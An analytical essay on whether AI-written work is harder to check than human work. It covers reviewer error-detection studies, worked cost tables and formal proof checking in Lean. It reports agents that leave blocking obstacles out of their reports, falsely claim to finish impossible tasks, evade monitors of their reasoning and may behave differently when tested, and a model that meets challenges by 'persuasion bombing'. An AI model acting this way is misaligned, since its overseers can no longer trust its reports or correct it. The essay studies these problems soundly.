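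The example assumes that people give better cues than Cartocci and colleagues found in dermatologists, with an AUC of 0.70 rather than 0.59. The dermatologists felt less than confident about 61% of their wrong judgements and 44% of their right ones. With cues that weak and a 10% error rate, getting down to 40 errors takes about 450 checks instead of 240, and AI work would need less review than human work once its error rate fell below about 7%. Models also give some cues, and the hedges that Sadi and colleagues counted would reduce the 600 checks for AI work to about 535. The gap between 450 and 535 doesn't measure a difference between people and AI, because the dermatologists were asked for their confidence and the models were not.

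Volume can matter more than cues. Suppose a clinic will accept ten wrong answers a month. If 4% of the AI's answers are wrong, the clinic can leave 250 unchecked, however many the system writes. It therefore has to check 750 answers out of 1,000, or 9,750 out of 10,000. If the clinic instead limits the percentage of answers that are wrong, the share it has to check doesn't rise with volume.

### Reviewers who miss errors

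Reviewers miss many errors in practice. In *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care* (2025), Joshua Biro and colleagues asked 20 doctors to reply to simulated patient messages using AI drafts. Four of the drafts contained planted errors. On average, the doctors missed the errors in about two-thirds of these four drafts, and only one doctor addressed the errors in all four.

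Expert readers of human work do no better on the nearest comparable test. For *What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability to detect them?* (2008), Sara Schroter and colleagues planted nine major errors in each of three papers and sent them to reviewers for the medical journal BMJ. The reviewers found an average of 2.6 of the nine errors in the first paper, or 29%, and a short training course barely improved their detection rate. A research paper is longer and harder than a message to a patient, so the two results don't show whether AI work or human work is easier to check. That would take an experiment in which the same reviewers read drafts containing the same planted errors, with half of the reviewers told that a colleague wrote the draft.

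Reviewers may do better when they have something to compare a draft with. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* describes a Yale study in which first-year medical students revised their own clinical notes using AI drafts. The drafts often left out important details, such as how long a symptom had lasted, but the students, who had already written their own version, generally maintained the quality of their notes. A doctor who saw only the AI draft would have found nothing in it to show that a detail was missing.

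Motivation matters as well as skill. Axios also cites a March 2026 paper that found service workers failed to validate AI content mainly because no one was paying attention to the errors. Under the incentive theory, people would also fail to check a colleague's work properly if nobody traced the mistakes they let through.

Missed errors change the worked example considerably. Suppose each check finds 80% of the errors present, and a second check of the same answer finds 80% of those the first missed.

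| Work | 40 errors left, all errors found | 40 errors left, 80% found | 10 errors left, all errors found | 10 errors left, 80% found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human, 10% wrong, cues | 240 | 525 | 810 | 1,288 |
| AI, 10% wrong, no cues | 600 | 750 | 900 | 1,625 |
| AI, 4% wrong, no cues | 0 | 0 | 750 | 938 |

A reviewer who wants to reduce the errors in a piece of work from 100 to ten now has to check some answers twice. The reviewer can use cues to choose which ones, so cues save 337 checks instead of 90. The rule that cues matter little when standards are strict therefore holds only for reviewers who rarely miss anything.

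A low initial error rate also matters more when reviewers miss most errors. If they find only a third, as the doctors did with the AI drafts, checking all 1,000 human answers once leaves about 67 errors, while the more accurate AI system has 40 before any review.

The second check also has to be independent of the first, and human readers' checks are not fully independent. In *Applying Code Inspection to Spreadsheet Testing*, Raymond Panko (1999) had students look for planted errors in a spreadsheet. Individuals found about 63% of the errors and groups of three found about 83%. If three readers each missed 37% independently, together they would miss only about 5% (0.37³). The groups missed about 17%, so their members evidently overlooked many of the same errors.

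AI reviewers are cheap enough to check everything, but they also miss errors. In its *GPT-6 Astra review* (2026), CodeRabbit, which sells code review, tested models on finding known bugs in software changes. Futurum Group's *GPT-6 Astra Sharpens Cross-File Bug Detection at a 2.5× Price* reports that GPT-6 Astra found 61.3% of the bugs and GPT-5.6 Sol found 59.0%. On changes that affected several files, Astra found 57.1% and Sol found 47.6%. These bugs are different from Panko's spreadsheet errors, so the similarity between Astra's score and a single student's is a coincidence.

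If a model found 61% of the errors in the worked example, one pass over the 1,000 answers would leave 39 of the 100 errors, and a clinic that could accept 40 would need no human search. To reduce the errors to ten, people would still have to check about 744 answers. Someone would also have to review the model's false alarms, which could take longer than the search if there were many.

### Time lost to poor work

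The most widely repeated estimate of the time lost to bad AI work comes from a 2025 survey of 1,150 American office workers by the coaching company BetterUp and researchers at Stanford. The survey's term for such work was "workslop", meaning AI output that looks finished but leaves the recipient to repair it. About 40% of respondents had received some in the previous month, and they reported spending almost two hours dealing with each instance.

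*AI assistants often write confident analyses of documents they never received* (Hetzscholdt, 2026), an essay written by Claude, gives the loss as $186 per employee per month. That seems to misread the survey, in which the $186 applies to the employees who receive workslop. The researchers' own article puts the loss at a little over $9 million a year for a company of 10,000, or about $76 per employee per month.

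The respondents estimated their own lost time and decided for themselves what was AI work. Some probably blamed AI for a bad memo that a colleague wrote without it, and others must have spent time on AI work without recognising it.

The survey did not ask about poor work by people, which older surveys suggest also wastes a lot of time. Josh Bernoff's *Bad Writing Is Destroying Your Company's Productivity* (2016) reported that 81% of 547 people who wrote for work said poorly written material wasted a lot of their time. Stripe's *The Developer Coefficient* (2018) found that software developers spent 3.8 hours a week dealing with bad code, years before models wrote much of it. These figures can't be compared directly because the surveys asked different people about different kinds of work. We therefore don't know whether AI has added to the time people spend repairing work or has replaced some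 of the human work they used to repair.

Any extra review time also has to be weighed against the time saved in writing. Suppose a person takes 30 minutes to write an answer and ten minutes to check one. To produce 1,000 answers with ten errors left, the human team in the first version of the example spends 500 hours writing and 135 hours checking. With AI answers that are wrong just as often but carry no cues, checking takes 150 hours and writing takes almost none. The missing cues add 15 hours of checking, a small fraction of the time the AI saves.

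That comparison assumes the clinic holds both kinds of work to the same standard. If it used to send out human answers unchecked and now checks AI answers as thoroughly as it can, it can lose much of the saving. When checking takes as long as writing, as it might with a legal argument, 900 checks take 450 hours, while writing the answers by hand takes 500. Axios similarly notes that double-checking can use up the hours AI saved, and that busy workers then start to cut corners.

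### Challenging the author

A reviewer can question whoever wrote an answer instead of checking it independently, but one study suggests that this can backfire badly with AI. Stackpole (2026), in Harvard Business Review, describes how 244 Boston Consulting Group consultants worked with a language model on a business problem. When they challenged its analysis, the model intensified its arguments instead of reconsidering, adding appeals to its credibility, to logic and to emotion. The researchers call this "persuasion bombing". According to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?*, the model also flooded users with data and analyses they hadn't requested.

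Hila Lifshitz, a co-author of the study, went further than the evidence when she told MIT's business school, MIT Sloan, that "the entire human-in-the-loop architecture is compromised". The study used GPT-4, a model from 2023, and its finding concerns reviewers who argue with a model inside the chat. The researchers themselves advise validating the model's answers outside the chat, which keeps the reviewer in the loop. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues' experiment supports that advice, since chatbots were more confident in an answer when it appeared as their own.

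A challenge is useful only if the model responds differently when it is wrong than when it is right. If a model backed down on 60% of its wrong answers and 20% of its right ones, challenging it would give the reviewer a cue as good as those in the worked example. If it defended every answer or gave in every time, the reviewer would learn nothing. Both kinds of behaviour exist. In Wu's experiment, the typical model dropped its stated preference 91% of the time after being told that the other reply was much better. The accounts of the BCG study do not cover how GPT-4 responded when a consultant challenged a correct answer, where a strong defence would have been appropriate.

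Another result from BCG shows how much harm a persuasive wrong answer can do, and it includes people working without AI. The BCG Henderson Institute reports that more than 750 consultants took part in the experiment, and that about 90% of those who used GPT-4 on a creative task improved their performance. Other participants got a business problem that the researchers chose because GPT-4 tended to get it wrong. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua et al., 2023) found that about 84% of consultants working alone solved it, compared with 60% to 70% of those using GPT-4. So people were wrong about 16% of the time on their own and about twice as often with AI. The experiment can't separate the effect of GPT-4's arguments from that of its first answer, which many consultants may have accepted unchallenged.

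Neither study had a group challenge a human colleague who was defending the same wrong analysis. People do defend their errors. Tetlock's experts said they had almost been right, and the lawyers in *Mata* stood by cases that did not exist. GPT-4 also does not seem to have been much more persuasive than professional persuaders. In *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts*, an experiment with 4,955 participants, its political messages were about as effective as theirs, and more effective on some issues. A junior consultant is probably less persuasive than a professional and, unlike GPT-4, gets tired of arguing.

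### Obstacles left out of agents' reports

The most useful cue an author can give a reviewer is exactly where the work might be wrong. An accountant who writes "I couldn't find the March receipts, so I estimated them" has told the reviewer which figure to check. AI agents, models that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, also write reports on what they have done, and a reviewer may read only the report.

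OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, released in November 2026, give this cue less reliably than their predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated office work. But in two tests they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Additional instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the models, discusses such behaviour under the heading "Blocker Deception".

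As a hypothetical example, suppose obstacles spoil 100 of an agent's 1,000 tasks and nothing else goes wrong. If the agent reports 80 of the obstacles, a reviewer can check those 80 tasks and leave 20 errors. If it reports only 50, the other 50 errors are among 950 tasks that look fine. The reviewer then has to check 570 of those as well, for a total of 620, to leave only 20 errors.

Since instructions helped, the models could evidently have reported many of the obstacles they omitted. That makes these omissions closer to bluffing than to confabulation. The effect of instructions also fits the theory that models disclose doubt when their training or instructions favour it. The result may not carry over fully to ordinary work, because a model might report obstacles more faithfully when it recognises a test. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, notes the system card's finding that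 Astra showed more signs of recognising when it was being evaluated.

Other tests of missing inputs have produced very different rates. Hetzscholdt's essay reports that when testers removed images, OpenAI's o3 still confidently answered questions about them 86.7% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5. In an outside test, the later GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed an impossible coding task in 29% of samples. The tasks differ, so these figures don't show a trend, but they show that a newer model isn't always more open about what it failed to do.

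People also leave obstacles and mishaps out of their reports. In 2012 the inspector general of the US health department estimated that hospitals' incident reporting systems had captured only 14% of the events that harmed Medicare patients. In most of the unreported cases, staff had not seen the event as one they needed to report. This rate isn't directly comparable to GPT-6.2 Astra's, because hospital staff were filling in a separate form about many kinds of events rather than describing a task they had just finished.

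A reviewer can check an agent's report instead of trusting it. The software that runs the agent can record every command, including each failed attempt to open a file, and a simple program can compare that record with the report. Few people leave such a complete record of their work. A reviewer can sometimes also read the model's written reasoning, though Mowshowitz notes that Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors of that reasoning in some tests. It is harder for an agent to mislead a reviewer who has records of its actions, provided that the agent can't edit them.

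### What stands behind human work

A patient who takes a doctor's word without checking it is relying on the medical schools and licensing boards that examined the doctor, the senior colleagues who supervised the early cases, and the courts that can order compensation. Much of the review of human work therefore happens before anyone reads the answer.

Licensing applies only partly to AI. Vafa and colleagues' results suggest that passing an exam is weaker evidence of general competence for a model than for a doctor. But a model can take a far longer test. If it answers *n* questions without an error, we can be 95% confident that its error rate on questions of the same kind is below about 3/*n*. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 questions, which a model can answer in an afternoon. A doctor who saw 20 patients a day would need 150 working days to see that many, and someone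 would have to establish the truth in every case.

Such a test covers one version of a model. When its maker replaces that version, the clinic has to run the test again, whereas a doctor doesn't need a new licence every few months. The questions must also resemble those patients ask, and patients phrase things in ways examiners don't expect.

A senior doctor checks nearly everything a new resident does, then checks less as the resident's record improves. A manager can treat an AI system the same way, starting with full review and then checking a random sample. Unlike a resident, who learns from each correction, a model usually makes the same mistake again in the next conversation unless someone changes its instructions or retrains it. But every copy of a model adds to a single track record, so if 1,000 clinics pooled their corrections and noted which version of the model they were using,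 they could learn in a week what one clinic would need many years to find out.

A second opinion protects against error only to the extent that it is independent of the first. In *Extent of diagnostic agreement among medical referrals*, Monica Van Such and colleagues (2017) examined the records of 286 patients whom primary care providers had referred to the Mayo Clinic. The final diagnosis was the same as the original in 12% of cases, more precise in 66% and distinctly different in 21%. These patients had been referred because their cases were difficult, so the 21% isn't the general rate of misdiagnosis, but it does suggest that a second doctor with more time and equipment often disagrees with the first. Asking the same AI model again provides much less protection against error, unless the model has to consult a reference book the second time.

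People and companies are liable for work they sign, even when AI produced it. The consulting firm Deloitte used AI in a report for the Australian government that contained false references. According to Hetzscholdt, Deloitte repaid A$97,587 of a contract worth A$440,000. Courts have fined lawyers who signed briefs with invented cases, and Axios mentions a reporter who lost a job for publishing quotations that AI had made up. These penalties give the person who signs a reason to check the work, but they don't protect a patient who asks a chatbot directly, unless the law makes the chatbot's owner liable for what it writes.

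Liability doesn't necessarily keep human experts careful either. *Relation between Malpractice Claims and Adverse Events Due to Negligence* (Russell Localio and colleagues, 1991) compared hospital records in New York with legal claims and found that fewer than 2% of the injuries caused by negligence led to a malpractice claim. A doctor who considered only the risk of being sued would have had little reason to admit doubt. Doctors have other reasons, such as conscience and the opinion of their colleagues, and a model's maker can try to train something similar into a model. But the public can't yet be as confident that this training has worked as it is that most doctors care about their patients.

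### Proofs that a machine can check

In some fields, a program can check every step of the work, so an error that sounds plausible is no harder to catch than an obvious one. Lean is a language for writing mathematical proofs that a program can check this way. Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) explains that Lean, introduced in 2013, reduces the need for mathematicians to keep rechecking their proofs by hand.

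To prove a theorem in Lean, an author states it precisely and supplies an argument. A small program called the kernel then checks whether each step follows from earlier ones by a fixed set of rules, and Lean rejects the proof if any step fails. The author's reputation, confidence and style don't affect the result. According to Lean's own timeline, a "vibe-coded" proof settled problem 707 on the mathematician Paul Erdős's list of questions in October 2025. Vibe coding means letting an AI write code without reading it closely, which would be reckless with most kinds of work.

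The most famous example is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, 2026) reports that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found the proof with the company's model Claude and released it on 20 November 2026. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, which would take more than six months to read at one line a second without sleep. The communities behind Lean and its shared mathematics library, Mathlib, certified it as correct the next day, after several independent checks, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). This case fits the bottom row of the worked example's table, where no errors may remain and the reviewer must check everything, except that a computer does the checking.

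People still have to read the statement of a theorem, because the kernel can't check whether it expresses what mathematicians meant. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) gives a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis for Mathlib. The hypothesis is that every complex number at which the zeta function equals zero has a real part of ½, apart from the known cases −2, −4, −6 and so on. The formal statement also excludes the input 1, where the zeta function has no value but Mathlib assigns it one for convenience. A reader has to understand such conventions to be sure the formal statement is right, but it is only a few lines long.

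An earlier attempt shows what can go wrong when authors write their own definitions. On the Lean community's forum, someone who had announced a formal proof of the Riemann hypothesis conceded that they hadn't fully understood how Lean handles restrictions on a function's inputs. They then announced a rebuilt version with a proof in place of a definition and no "axioms" or "sorry". An axiom is a statement that Lean accepts without proof, and "sorry" is a placeholder for a missing step. Code containing either can run without an error and prove nothing. Lean can list every axiom and placeholder a theorem depends on, so a reviewer can find them without reading the whole proof.

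Few professional questions allow this kind of check. Programmers can prove that some software meets a specification, and a lawyer can use a computer to confirm that a cited case exists. A program could look up the patient's two medicines in a table of known interactions and catch an answer that contradicts the table. But it could not establish that the table is complete or that the patient has mentioned everything else they take.
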